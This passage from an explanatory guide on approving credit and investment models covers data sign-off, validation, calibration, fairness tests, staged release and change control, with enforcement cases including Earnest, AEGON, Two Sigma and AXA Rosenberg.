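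If a field is a strong proxy, the signatory should ask what the lender would lose by dropping it. Suppose dropping the field raises defaults on 6,000 loans from 5% to 5.1%. Those six extra defaults would leave the lender £60,000 worse off than if the loans had been repaid. The signatory can weigh this loss against the harm to applicants whose scores the field lowers. Fairness tests on the finished model come at the next approval, but a field is easier to remove before the model is built.

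### The Earnest settlement

On 10 July 2025, Massachusetts announced a settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender, that partly concerned a field of this kind. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million and change its practices. The settlement document, the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, details the allegations. Earnest denied them and did not admit to breaking any law.

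Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate at which borrowers from a particular college default. Two applicants with the same salary and debts could therefore get different scores because past borrowers from their colleges had defaulted at different rates. The attorney general alleged that using the rate penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. The US Department of Education publishes the rate, so it could easily have passed checks on accuracy and origin, but the alleged fault was in using it to judge individuals.

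The attorney general also objected to how Earnest had trained its models. Staff had allegedly chosen fields for the refinancing model without firm procedures for deciding whether those fields would predict default. Earnest then allegedly designed its model for new student loans at least partly to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. Until 2018, underwriters could in practice override the model's recommendations, but Earnest had no written policy for exceptions and kept no regular record of them.

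A model trained on past lending decisions learns to predict whether staff would have approved an applicant rather than whether the applicant will repay. It could match the staff's decisions 95% of the time and score very well in testing without predicting repayment any better than they did. An adviser told Züger and colleagues about credit staff who rejected every business in a sector because of one old default. A model trained on those decisions would learn to reject those businesses too.

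Earnest's policy required a form of data sign-off, in which the compliance officer was to receive written certification that each new lending criterion met the company's fair-lending policy. According to the attorney general, no employee ever sent one. A criterion should not have entered the model without this certification, but apparently nobody had to check for it before adding the criterion.

The settlement bars Earnest from using the Cohort Default Rate or a college's rank in its models. At least once a year, the company must list the data it used to train and test each model. It must also keep each application's inputs, the model's prediction, the decision and, for loans it makes, the repayment history. With those records, a later developer could train a model on repayment instead of underwriters' decisions.

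### Whether the lender may use a field

Since the settlement, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has amended its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that the amendment removes the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking practice could be unlawful because of its unequal results. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* reports a federal lawsuit seeking to overturn the change.

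Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises lenders to keep checking for proxy discrimination, and notes that they can still be liable for unequal results under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists Massachusetts among the states with strict rules of their own, and the case against Earnest relied on that state's consumer protection law as well as ECOA. A lender that operates in several states therefore needs to determine whether it can legally use each data field in each state.

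FinRegLab points out that contracts and privacy law matter too. A lender might have bought bank-account data to detect fraud, under a licence that does not cover lending decisions. The signatory should see the licence itself, because a developer may know only that the data are on the company's server.

### Share prices, publication dates and failed companies

The invented fund can check the cases it turned down more easily than a lender can. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), a study of automated crypto trading, notes that a rejected token still has a visible market after the decision, whereas a refused loan leaves no outcome. A share the fund decides not to buy can also be tracked this way. But the fund's database may differ from what an investor could have known at the time. This matters most in a backtest, which runs a model on past data to see what it would have earned.

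*Look-ahead bias* means using facts before they were public. Suppose a company's financial year ends on 31 December and it announces unexpectedly high profits on 10 March, lifting its shares from £10 to £11. If the database files the profit under 31 December, a backtest can "buy" on 2 January at £10 and record a 10% gain that depended on unpublished accounts. To expose the error, the fund should record when each fact was published and rerun the backtest using only what was public before each trade. The model now buys at £11, and the gain disappears. The fund also needs the figures as first published, because companies sometimes correct them later.

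Language models make this harder to control because the later facts may be in the model itself. If a model was trained on text from 2024, that text may include what happened to a company after a 2019 headline. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents models trained only on text up to a fixed year. On 61,290 stock headlines and groups of headlines from 2014 to 2024, a one-standard-deviation rise in the instruction-trained version's signal was associated with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. The figures for two ordinary models of the same general type were 0.295 and 0.261. On this task at least, a fund could insist on a date-limited model without losing much predictive power.

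*Survivorship bias* comes from leaving out companies that failed. Scarone and Baeza-Yates note that many datasets on investment funds have the same flaw, because they cover only funds still in operation. Suppose 20 shares halve in price. Fifteen then rise by 40%, and five become worthless when the companies collapse. If the data supplier lists only companies that still trade, buying after a sharp fall appears to earn 40%. The true average is

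(15 × 40% − 5 × 100%) ÷ 20 = 5%

The fund can check for missing companies by comparing the data with a list of every company that was trading at the start of the period. Some of the missing companies will have been taken over at a good price, so the fund needs each one's final value and shouldn't assume a total loss.

### When to refuse

The signatory should refuse the data if any of these problems remains:

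- The label records what staff decided, but the model is supposed to predict repayment.
- A sample of original files turns up too many wrong outcomes. Two errors in 50 loans is 4%, almost as large as the 5% default rate the model is meant to learn.
- Nobody can show where an important field came from, or that the firm may lawfully use it for this purpose.
- A field closely tracks race or sex, and the developers have not shown what the lender would lose by dropping it.
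- The share data lack publication dates or leave out failed companies, and the developers want to use a backtest as evidence.

Almost every lender lacks outcomes for the applicants it refused, so the signatory should more often narrow the approval than refuse it. If the old cut-off was a credit score of 660, the signatory could approve the data only for a model that scores people at or above 660. A case reviewer would handle anyone below that until the lender had evidence from a random sample.

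## Approving the trained model

Once the data have passed, the developers train a model and hand it to the validator, along with its code, its documentation and their test results. FinRegLab divides validation into a review of the model's design and a set of performance tests.

Many banks let validators comment while the developers are building the model, because a late objection to the choice of data can force the developers to start again. But a validator who helped choose the design may be reluctant to reject it later. FinRegLab recommends early comments as long as the formal validation stays independent. A bank with enough staff could have one validator advise the developers and another test the model.

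### Rebuilding the model and checking its design

The validator begins by recreating the model from the data and comparing its predictions with those of the developers' version. This is harder with machine learning than with older methods. Training often involves random choices, and the software may rely on free tools that outsiders keep updating, so the same code can produce a different model a few months later. If the validator can't reproduce the model, nobody can be sure that the test results apply to the model the lender will use.

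The design review covers the developers' main choices, such as which facts to include and how complex to make the model. Reviewers also check for *leakage*, which means training on information that won't exist when the lender decides. Suppose one field counts phone calls from the collections department. This count predicts default very well in tests, because only borrowers who have fallen behind get such calls, but it is zero for every new applicant.

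### Testing on later loans

A flexible model can learn accidental patterns in its training data that do not hold for other borrowers, which is called *overfitting*. FinRegLab's "gold standard" for detecting it is a test on borrowers who are not in the training data, from a later period. The invented lender could train on loans from 2022 to 2024 and test on 4,000 loans from early 2025, whose one-year outcomes it now knows.

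Developers often resist holding back the newest loans for testing because they want to train on them. One alternative is *cross-validation*, which splits the training data into, say, five parts, trains the model on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been used for testing. Every loan then contributes to training, but if all the parts come from the same years, the results can't show how the model performs when the economy changes.

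The validator also makes small changes to the inputs. If an extra £10 of monthly income moves an applicant from 6% to 11%, the model is too unstable to use near a cut-off.

### Calibration

A model can put applicants in the right order of risk and still get the level of risk wrong. Calibration is the match between predicted probabilities and what actually happens. On the 4,000 test loans, the lender's model predicts an average default rate of 5%, or 200 defaults. In fact, 260 borrowers default, which is 6.5%. Some difference is normal, and its typical size, the standard error, is

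√(4,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 13.78 defaults

The gap of 60 is about 4.4 standard errors. A gap of more than two standard errors occurs by chance only about one time in 20, and a gap of 4.4 almost never does.

This formula assumes that borrowers default independently. If a large local employer closes, many may default together, so the number of defaults can vary much more than the formula implies. The model might then have been right about ordinary times, but it would still be wrong about recent loans, and the 60 extra defaults leave the lender £600,000 worse off than the model predicted.

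If the ranking is sound, the developers can recalibrate the model without retraining it. The odds of default (the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment) are about 1.32 times as high at a default rate of 6.5% as at 5%. Multiplying every applicant's odds by 1.32 keeps their order and raises a prediction of 9% to about 11.6%. For that applicant, a case reviewer would have seen an expected profit of £100 with the original model, but would see an expected loss of about £160 with the recalibrated one.

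Recalibration also changes the recommendations. Applicants the model first placed between about 5.4% and 7% move from approval to referral, and those between about 10.2% and 13% move from referral to refusal. The head of lending therefore needs to recalculate the case reviewers' workload. The validator should test the correction on loans that the developers did not use to calculate it, since it will naturally fit the ones they did use.

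Before accepting one correction for all borrowers, the validator should check which borrowers account for the extra defaults. If 400 of the test borrowers were newly self-employed, and the model predicted 20 defaults among them but 80 occurred, then the other 3,600 defaulted exactly as often as predicted. Raising everyone's predicted odds would overstate the risk for nine borrowers in ten and still badly understate it for the newly self-employed. If the gap is similar across all types of borrower, as we assume in the lender's case, a general correction is appropriate.

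### Comparison with a simpler model

FinRegLab reports that some banks require developers to build a traditional model as a benchmark, and that a complex model generally has to predict better to justify its use. Banks differ on how much better it has to be.

Suppose the lender asks its new machine-learning model and its existing logistic regression to choose the safest 3,000 of the 4,000 test loans. The new model's choices include 120 defaults and the old model's include 135, a difference worth £150,000. The two models agree on 2,700 loans, so the whole improvement comes from the 300 that each chooses and the other rejects:

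| Loans chosen by | Number | Defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 2,700 | 100 |
| New model only | 300 | 20 |
| Old model only | 300 | 35 |

This comparison is called a *swap-set analysis*. The gap between 20 and 35 defaults is only about 2.1 standard errors, so the evidence for the new model is much weaker than the evidence that it needs recalibration. The validator might ask for a second test period before recommending the more complex model. The swap set also shows who the change affects. If most of the 300 borrowers the new model drops are under 25, the approver should know that before signing.

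### Explanations

Validators use several tools to see what a complex model has learned. *Shapley values* divide one prediction among the applicant's characteristics. If the average prediction is 5% and an applicant gets 9%, heavy credit-card use might add 3 percentage points and a short time in the job 2, while savings subtract 1. A *partial dependence plot* shows how the average prediction changes as one input changes. It might show predicted risk falling as income rises, then jumping above £90,000 because the training data contain few people who earned that much.

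Explanation tools show how the model behaves, not why people default. They can also mislead when inputs are closely related, as income and rent often are, because the tool may divide the inputs' influence on the result arbitrarily. FinRegLab reports that a few banks therefore put their choice of explanation tool through the same risk process they use for models. This check matters most where the lender uses the tool to write the reasons in refusal letters, because a faulty tool could lead the lender to give thousands of people the wrong reason.

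OSFI expects the validator to judge whether a model is explainable enough for its intended use. A lender that must give reasons for refusing loans needs a more explainable model than a fund that only wants to know whether a share ranking depends too heavily on one industry.

### Unequal approval rates

Suppose the model would recommend approval for 60% of applicants in one ethnic group and 45% in another. The ratio is

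45 ÷ 60 = 0.75

Under a common rule of thumb from US employment guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning. The ratio of 0.75 means that the model affects the two groups very differently and that someone needs to find out why. It does not prove that the lender discriminates, since the groups may differ in income or existing debt, and a ratio of 0.85 would not prove that the model is fair.

The first thing to check is the sample size. The 15-point gap is almost seven standard errors if each group has 1,000 applicants, but only about 1.4 if each has 40, in which case it could easily be chance.

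The validator then checks calibration separately for each group. If the model predicts that 8% of borrowers in the second group will default and only 5% do, it overstates their risk and probably turns away people who would repay. If its predictions are accurate for both groups, the unequal approval rates reflect differences in measured risk. This evidence is incomplete because the lender doesn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

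Even if the model predicts accurately, the lender must still decide whether to accept the gap. Another model might approve 58% of one group and 49% of the other, a ratio of 0.84, with the same number of defaults. The validator should ask whether the developers looked for such a model, because the lender would find it hard to defend the original if one was available. FinRegLab's framework offers little help with these tests. It does not cover fair-lending requirements in depth because federal regulators were amending them when it was published.

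### From findings to a decision

The validator's report should state the findings and the limits within which the tests support the model. Under OSFI's guidance, the approver judges whether the model suits its intended use and typically also affirms the risk rating and the assessment of the risk that remains after controls.

| Finding | Reasonable decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Good results on later loans, with no serious weakness | Approve within stated limits | The tests cover the intended use |
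| Sound ranking, but predicted defaults are too low | Approve once a recalibrated version passes | The fault has a simple remedy |
| Poor predictions for one small group | Approve, with those cases sent to a reviewer | The condition deals with the known flaw |
| No improvement on logistic regression | Refuse, and keep the simpler model | The complexity brings risk without a benefit |
| Nobody can reproduce the model | Refuse | The test results may describe a different model |

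A condition of approval should address the weakness the validator found. If the model is unreliable for newly self-employed applicants, referring them to a human reviewer protects them from a bad prediction, provided the reviewer knows about the weakness. With closer monitoring alone, the lender would only learn later how many bad loans it had made.

The lender's main model ranks applicants soundly, but it fails on calibration and its approval ratio of 0.75 is unexplained. The chief risk officer should approve it only after the recalibrated version passes on fresh loans and the validator has checked calibration by group and compared the model with fairer alternatives. Until then, the model stays out of use. If it overstates one group's risk, she should refuse it and send it back to the developers.

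Her written approval might then allow its use for personal loans of up to £15,000 to people with credit scores of 660 or more. Anyone who later wants to use it for mortgages would have to ask for approval again, because the tests did not measure how it performs on mortgages.

### AEGON's unvalidated models

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) case *In the Matter of AEGON USA Investment Management, LLC* (2018) describes an investment adviser that used models to manage clients' money without first confirming that they worked. In 2010 the firm asked an analyst to build the models. He had recently earned an MBA but had no experience of managing portfolios and no formal training in financial modelling, and the firm gave him little guidance.

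In autumn 2011, internal auditors warned that the firm had no formal controls over model development and no periodic independent validation. Two senior managers estimated that they could resolve the concerns by 31 March 2012. Meanwhile, an employee in the risk department learned that the firm planned to launch a fund at the end of October and have its model reviewed in November. He told senior managers that they were continuing to "put the cart before the horse".

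The firm went ahead with the launch and, instead of fully validating the model, arranged a "peer review" that did not examine its logic, methods or formulas. Within three days of the launch, even this review had found that the weights for dividing up the fund's money did not add up to 100%. The firm corrected the errors it had found, and in November 2012 it launched two more funds that used versions of the first fund's models, still without validating them.

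Formal validation began in summer 2013, and the firm eventually found more than 50 errors in its models. Some formulas used plain numbers in place of percentages, such as 1.77 instead of 1.77%, which makes a figure 100 times too large. A validator who rebuilt the model from its documentation would have had a good chance of finding this error. The analyst said in a 2012 podcast that the model handled the trades and he had no power to override it, so no case reviewer was in place to catch the error later.

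The firm stopped using one fund's model in September 2013 but did not tell investors. According to the SEC's *Transamerica Entities to Pay $97 Million to Investors* (2018), the adviser and three affiliates agreed to pay affected investors $97.6 million, including a $36.3 million penalty. The former global chief investment officer paid $65,000 and another former manager $25,000. None of them admitted or denied the findings.

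The charges centred on misleading investors and on poor compliance procedures, so the case does not establish a general duty to validate every model. But the firms had advertised "model-driven" investing without checking that the models worked. The case also shows that effective challenge requires both expertise and standing. The risk employee recognised the problem and warned about it, but did not have the standing to stop the launch.

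### The US guidance and Canada's demand for independence

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance for US banks, on 17 April 2026. The Fed issued it jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The new guidance keeps effective challenge and describes validation as reviewing the model's design, comparing its predictions with real outcomes, and continuing to monitor it.

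Validation generally comes before a model's first use, but the agencies allow exceptions, such as for an urgent business need. The bank should then pay closer attention to the model's limitations, tell the relevant people about them and decide on controls, such as a limit on use. If unemployment jumped and the invented lender's old model became useless, it might be safer to use an unvalidated replacement on 500 applications a month, with a person deciding each one.

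The agencies do not define "urgent", so a sales team could use the word for any launch date it wants to keep. AEGON's adviser wanted to start gathering assets, which should not count as urgent. A bank that allows the exception for urgent cases should name who can grant it and set a date when the permission ends.

The agencies say that the quality of validation depends on its rigour and effectiveness rather than on how the bank organises its risk function. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) contrasts this with the old guidance, which dealt in detail with separate reporting lines and validators' pay and authority to challenge developers. OSFI, by comparison, explicitly says that model review should be independent of model development.

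The difference between the US and Canadian approaches is smaller than it first appears, because the US agencies still say that effective challenge requires enough independence to stay objective. They are also right that a separate department can do shallow work. But a developer who entered 1.77 instead of 1.77% may repeat the tests thoroughly and make the same mistake each time. The Canadian approach is safer for a model that affects thousands of loans.

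The US guidance is also less detailed than before. Orrick notes that it no longer sets out specific procedures for comparing a model with a benchmark or for analysing overrides. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, withdrew the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models. SR 26-2 is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Examiners will not criticise a bank simply for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of law or an unsafe practice.

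SR 26-2 also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must use their general risk management to choose controls for these systems. American Banker's *regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers are left to sort out many of the concerns themselves. But CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June, citing unnamed sources, that regulators were using existing frameworks, including model risk management, to assess banks' AI. A bank would therefore be unwise to treat the exclusion as permission to skip validation.

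### When the model writes text

A default model produces one number per applicant, which the validator can later compare with the outcome. A language model may include 40 factual claims in a credit memo and may write the memo differently each time. According to Steptoe, the OCC recognises in its November framework that a single validation may not be enough for systems whose outputs vary or whose behaviour changes with new instructions or a supplier's update.

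The validator can measure the variation with repeated runs. Suppose the lender's system writes ten memos for each of 50 past applications, and in four cases (8%) it recommends approval in some runs and refusal in others. For those four applicants, the recommendation depends on chance. But consistency is not enough, because a system can repeat the same error in all ten memos.

The next test compares each claim with its source. A checker marks the claim as supported, contradicted or missing from the file. Even a low error rate adds up over a long memo. If 2% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, the share of 40-claim memos with at least one error is

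1 − 0.98⁴⁰ = 55%

Even if the validator finds no errors in 300 claims, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1%, which would put an error in about a third of memos. The validator should grade errors by their consequences, since a wrong income matters more than a misspelt street name. Running the same check on memos written by staff would show whether the system is better or worse than what it replaces.

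Checking the memo's claims cannot reveal what it leaves out. If an applicant's bank statements show three missed rent payments and the memo omits them, every sentence in it may still be true. The checker therefore also has to list the important facts in the original file before reading the memo, then look for each one in it.

The validator should also test the whole workflow, from the uploaded documents to the page the case reviewer sees. Suppose the scanning software reads a monthly salary of £1,200 as £12,000. The language model copies that figure correctly, so a check against the scanned text finds no error. Only a comparison with the original payslip reveals the mistake. The fund could have a similar problem if its search tool retrieves last year's accounts and the research writer summarises them accurately.

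The validator can test for such failures by planting known errors, such as a payslip that belongs to another applicant or two documents with conflicting information about a debt, and recording whether the system flags them. The results may support a narrower use than the developers wanted. If the lender's system summarises documents accurately but changes its recommendation in 8% of cases, the approver could remove the recommendation from the memo and let the system write only the summary.

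## Approving deployment and later changes

The chief risk officer approves the lender's scorecard based on tests with past loans. The head of lending needs to know how the scorecard will work on live applications before signing off on its release.

### What the validator's tests leave open

Live data can differ from test data. Suppose the training records show income after tax, but the online form asks for income before tax. An applicant who earns £2,500 a month before tax and takes home £2,000 would be scored as if she took home £2,500, so she would look safer than she is. Tests on the old records cannot detect this, because the fault is in the link between the form and the model.

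OSFI expects firms to check that the two sets of data are consistent and to test the model in the live system, but lets them decide how close the match should be. The lender could type 200 past applications into the live form, working from the original payslips, and investigate every score that differs from the validator's.

The conditions attached to the model also create work. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 monthly applications fall outside the chief risk officer's limits on loan size and credit score and go to case reviewers, and the model refers another 2,000 of the 8,000 it may score. The lender's two reviewers then have

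280 hours × 60 ÷ 4,000 = 4.2 minutes

for each application, half the time they had when they saw only the model's referrals. The head of lending needs four reviewers to get back to 8.4 minutes, and should train them in the model's known weaknesses before the release.

The lender also needs a fallback in case the model fails. At 8.4 minutes each, one person can review 1,000 applications a month, so reviewing every application by hand would take ten people. The old model is a more realistic fallback, and OSFI expects firms to keep a retired model and its documentation for a set period, partly for this purpose. But the old model won't work if the lender has cancelled its data supply, so staff should rehearse the switch back.

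### Releasing the model in stages

A staged release limits the damage from faults that the tests missed. The lender might use four stages:

| Stage | Monthly applications that staff decide with the new model | Main question | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | None, though it scores all 8,000 | Do the live data and systems work? | Live and test scores differ and nobody can explain why |
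| Small share | 500 | Can staff use it, and are refusal letters correct? | Eight borrowers miss their first payment, or a letter gives a wrong reason |
| Half | 4,000 | Can reviewers keep up? | 36 borrowers miss their first payment, or review time falls below six minutes |
| Full use | 8,000 | Do borrowers default as often as predicted? | Defaults exceed the forecast by more than two standard errors |

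In silent running, the new model scores live applications while staff keep using the old one to make decisions. OSFI accepts parallel runs like this as an effective way to replace a model. If the two models disagree on 640 of the 8,000 applications in the first month, for example, staff can read a random 100 of the 640 and look for a pattern, such as an income of zero for everyone who applied through one branch. Silent running can't show how reviewers will react to the new model's recommendations, because reviewers don't see those recommendations.

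For the second stage, the lender should choose the 500 applications at random, since branch managers might pick easy ones. If it approves 60% of them, it makes 300 loans. Suppose the model has a serious fault and these borrowers default at a rate of 12%. The lender would then lose an average of £200 per loan, or £60,000 on a month's lending. With all 8,000 applications, the loss would be £960,000.

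A small stage produces little evidence. Defaults can take a year to appear, so the lender watches for missed first payments. Suppose 1% of borrowers normally miss theirs, which is three in 300. Eight or more would occur by chance in about 1% of months, so eight is a reasonable limit. But if the new model has doubled the true rate to 2%, the lender will reach that limit in only about a quarter of months.

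When the rollout covers half of all applications, the lender makes 2,400 loans a month and expects 24 missed first payments. A limit of 36 still gives a false alarm in only about 1% of months, and it detects a doubling of the missed-payment rate about 96% of the time. The small stage is therefore good for finding confused staff and faulty letters, but the lender has to wait for the next stage to learn much about credit risk.

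The lender should set these limits before the release, because a manager who has promised a launch date can easily dismiss eight missed payments as a coincidence.

Systems that write text need different limits. National Law Review reports that the OCC recognises that an AI system can run normally in a technical sense while doing the wrong thing. An alarm that only detects crashes is therefore not enough. Banks could add circuit breakers, which halt a system when a measure passes a set level. For example, a circuit breaker might halt the lender's credit-memo system when reviewers have had to correct a figure in more than five of the last 100 memos.

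At the fund, silent running means recording what the manager would have bought from the new ranking, without buying it. The results flatter the model a little because imaginary orders do not move prices. The fund might then let the model guide £2 million of purchases, or 1% of its holdings. A few months at this size can show whether the orders match the ranking, but not whether the model makes money. Suppose its choices beat the market by 3 percentage points a year on average, with a standard deviation of 6 points from year to year. After *t* years, the standard error of the average is 6 ÷ √*t*, and the lead reaches two standard errors when

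3 = 2 × 6 ÷ √*t*, or *t* = 16 years

No fund will run a pilot for 16 years, so the chief investment officer has to rely mainly on the backtest for evidence of profit and on the staged release to catch mechanical faults.

### What the release approval should state

The approval should be specific enough for someone who was not at the meeting to tell whether the model is still within it. The lender's might read:

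| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Permitted use | Recommendations on personal loans of up to £15,000, for people with credit scores of 660 or more |
| Excluded use | Mortgages, business loans and setting interest rates |
| Version | Scorecard 3.1, with its parameters, data feeds and cut-offs of 7% and 13% |
| Limits | 500 applications a month until the head of lending signs for the next stage, plus the stop limits for each stage |
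| Who can switch it off | Model owner, head of lending or chief risk officer; the duty manager outside office hours |
| Fallback | Scorecard 2.4, ready within an hour |
| Expiry | 30 June 2028 |
| Signature | Head of lending, with name and date |

According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the OCC similarly suggests that a bank may document what a generative or agentic system is and is not designed to do, who may use it, which data it may access, and when a person must review or suspend it. The OCC adds that banks may state these boundaries in terms they can test. A description such as "supports lending staff" would fail that standard because almost any use would fit it.

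Examiners may also treat using a model outside its approved purpose as a control failure, even when the result looks reasonable. If a loan officer uses the scorecard for a £20,000 loan it wasn't approved for and the borrower repays, the lender has still lost track of where it uses the model.

OSFI expects firms to record a next review date, but an expiry date is stronger. A busy validator can postpone a review while the model keeps running, but somebody has to renew an expiring approval to keep the model in use. When the approval expires on 30 June 2028, the lender will know the one-year outcomes of all loans made up to the end of June 2027, so the head of lending will have actual defaults to review. The model could stop over a holiday because nobody renewed the approval, so the approval should say that the lender then returns to the fallback.

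### The EU's legal sign-off for trading algorithms

For automated trading, Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a person designated by the firm's senior management to authorise the deployment or substantial update of a trading algorithm, system or strategy. Better Regulation's *Article 5 General methodology* lists the article as applicable since 3 January 2018, with no known changes. Britain's retained version requires the same sign-off.

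Before deployment, the firm must limit how many financial instruments the algorithm trades, how many trading venues it uses, the price, value and number of its orders, and the positions it builds up. The firm must also be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately (a kill function). For every material change to the software, the firm must record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it.

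The sign-off applies only to algorithms that lead to order execution. In February 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, published its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. Under the briefing, using an algorithm only to alert a trader to an opportunity does not count as algorithmic trading, as long as the execution is not algorithmic.

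If an EU investment firm ran the invented fund and a trader chose the price, size and timing of each order, the firm would not need the Article 5 authorisation for its ranking model. If a trading program split the £4 million purchase into batches, that would be algorithmic trading, and the firm would need the authorisation for at least that program.

If software sets an order's price or quantity, ESMA counts it as algorithmic trading even if a trader then approves the order, so the rules on algorithmic trading still apply. This is stricter than the American tiers for AI, in which human approval can help move a system into a lower tier.

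Article 5 of the regulation doesn't require the designated person to be independent of the people who built or will use the algorithm, so a firm could designate its head of trading. The firm's risk function must produce a validation report, but only once a year. A firm that wants an independent check before release should designate someone from the risk function, or require a second signature from it.

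### Which changes are material

ESMA defines a material change or substantial update as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, its risk profile or its compliance with the rules. Its examples include new decision rules, new markets, different risk limits, a replacement data supplier and retraining. The definition, read literally, covers almost any edit, because even a small correction may alter behaviour. If every edit needs full approval, staff will save up useful corrections or stop reporting small ones.

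A lender can use a fixed set of past cases to test whether a change is material. For example, it could run 1,000 old applications through the approved and proposed versions, and call the change material if more than ten recommendations differ. Changes to the model's purpose or permissions should count as material regardless of the result. The OCC (2026) points out that a simple agent that can initiate transactions may present more risk than a sophisticated model that only drafts documents.

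Small changes can also add up, as ESMA warns. Suppose developers adjust the scorecard every month, and each adjustment changes eight recommendations in 1,000. No single adjustment exceeds the limit of ten, but after a year as many as 96 in 1,000 recommendations may differ from those the approver saw. The lender should therefore compare each proposal with the last version that somebody approved, rather than last month's.

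The table shows which earlier sign-offs each kind of change should reopen:

| Change | Sign-offs to reopen | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on newer loans | Data, trained model, deployment | New records can contain new errors |
| New cut-offs | Deployment, and part of the trained model's | The predictions stay the same, but their consequences change |
| A self-learning model passes its agreed limits | Data, trained model, deployment | It is no longer close to the version that passed |
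| Edited prompt | Trained model; also deployment if the task or permissions change | New wording can change both facts and recommendations |
| Supplier's update | Trained model, deployment; also data if the sources change | The firm may have a different model under the same name |
| Use on more cases or a new product | Risk rating, deployment; also data and trained model for a new product | The old tests may not cover the new applicants |

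Any of these changes also affects individual recommendations still waiting for a decision. If the lender replaces the scorecard on Monday, its reviewers should not use Friday's scores to approve loans on Tuesday. The lender should score those applications again and tell the reviewer which recommendations have changed.

The validator needs to review a new cut-off, even if it looks like a purely commercial decision. If the head of lending wants to raise the automatic approval limit from a 7% to a 9% predicted chance of default, the validator should check whether applicants between those limits default as often as predicted, because no case reviewer will now see their files. The validator does not need to test the whole scorecard again, but has to recalculate approval rates for different ethnic groups, because these also depend on the cut-off.

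A self-learning model updates itself from new data, perhaps every night, which is too often for a committee to approve each version. OSFI lets each firm set its own criteria for deciding when such a model has materially changed. The approver can sign off on a range of behaviour instead of a single version. For example, the lender might accept an update only if the updated model makes the same recommendation as the approved version on at least 990 of the 1,000 old applications. If an update fails the test, the system keeps the previous version and alerts the validator.

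Staff can easily change a prompt, the written instruction to a language model, without treating the edit as a model change. Someone might change "list all missed payments" to "list the main missed payments" to shorten the lender's credit memos, and the system could then leave out missed rent. The validator can reuse the 50 past applications kept for testing the memo writer to compare memos from the two prompts. The lender should store prompts with the model's code so that every edit leaves a record.

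### When a supplier changes the model

A supplier can replace a language model without changing the product's name or appearance. Suppose an update raises the share of wrong claims in the lender's credit memos from 2% to 4%. If errors are independent, the share of 40-claim memos with at least one error rises from 55% to 80%.

A case reviewer who reads one memo at a time probably won't notice if the share of wrong claims rises from 2% to 4%. The lender could detect the change by running the same 20 files through the system every morning and checking the figures and recommendations against known answers. If those files contain 800 claims, the expected number of wrong ones rises from 16 to 32, which is easy to see.

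The OCC encourages banks to consider whether their contracts require suppliers to give advance notice of material changes, National Law Review reports. For trading algorithms, ESMA says that a firm should be able to suspend an outsourced system without the supplier's consent. A lender should also ask the supplier to keep the current version available and unchanged for, say, 90 days after announcing a replacement, so that the validator can test the new version while staff keep using the old one.

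Canadian firms asked OSFI for a grace period to validate suppliers' updates after deploying them, because they have limited control over when those updates arrive. OSFI refused, but it lets firms adopt an exceptions policy that allows limited and specific uses before validation is complete.

The firms had a point, since refusing an update that fixes a security flaw could be more dangerous than accepting it. Under the exception, the lender could accept an urgent update for summarising bank statements, but turn off the loan recommendations and have staff compare every summary with the original statement until the validator has finished.

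### Two Sigma's unprotected parameters

A firm's release procedure may not cover every part of a model. On 16 January, the SEC (2025) announced settled charges against two investment advisers that operate together as Two Sigma, a New York hedge fund manager. According to Global Trading's *Two Sigma fined US$90m by SEC over trading model scandal*, the firm stored model code in a secure file that only its engineering team could update. But it kept the parameters of some live models, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, in a database that staff could freely edit.

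Employees knew of the problem in or before March 2019. In November 2021, one employee allegedly began changing parameters without approval. According to Carlton Fields' *Builder of Investment Models Deviates From Blueprint*, the employee made dozens of changes, which materially affected 14 live models. Some clients lost about $165 million, while others made more than $400 million in unintended gains.

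The SEC later brought a separate case against the employee, alleging that the employee presented the models' forecasts as unique when the changes had made them effectively copies of other Two Sigma models' forecasts. Such copying is hard to find by testing one model at a time, because a copied forecast can still be good. A fund that mistakes two copies of a forecast for two independent reasons to buy a share may buy twice as much of it as it should.

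Two Sigma repaid the affected funds and accounts $165 million and agreed to pay $90 million in civil penalties, without admitting or denying wrongdoing. The penalties covered a breach of the rule that protects whistleblowers as well as the problems with the models.

Two Sigma should have made it technically impossible for anyone to put their own parameter changes into live use without a second person's approval. A written rule would have been weaker, because an employee willing to make secret changes could ignore it. A daily comparison of the live parameters with the approved ones would have been a backup. The unintended gains also show that a firm should investigate when a model makes more money than expected, as well as when it loses money, because the model may have changed in either case.

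### AXA Rosenberg's concealed error

At AXA Rosenberg, an investment manager that also relied on computer models, the trouble arose after an employee found a mistake in the code. According to the SEC's order of 3 February 2011, the error was introduced in 2007. One program estimated risks, and another used the estimates to choose clients' holdings. Some of the figures passed between them were decimals and others were percentages. The second program failed to put them on the same scale, so it gave too little weight to some risks common to many shares.
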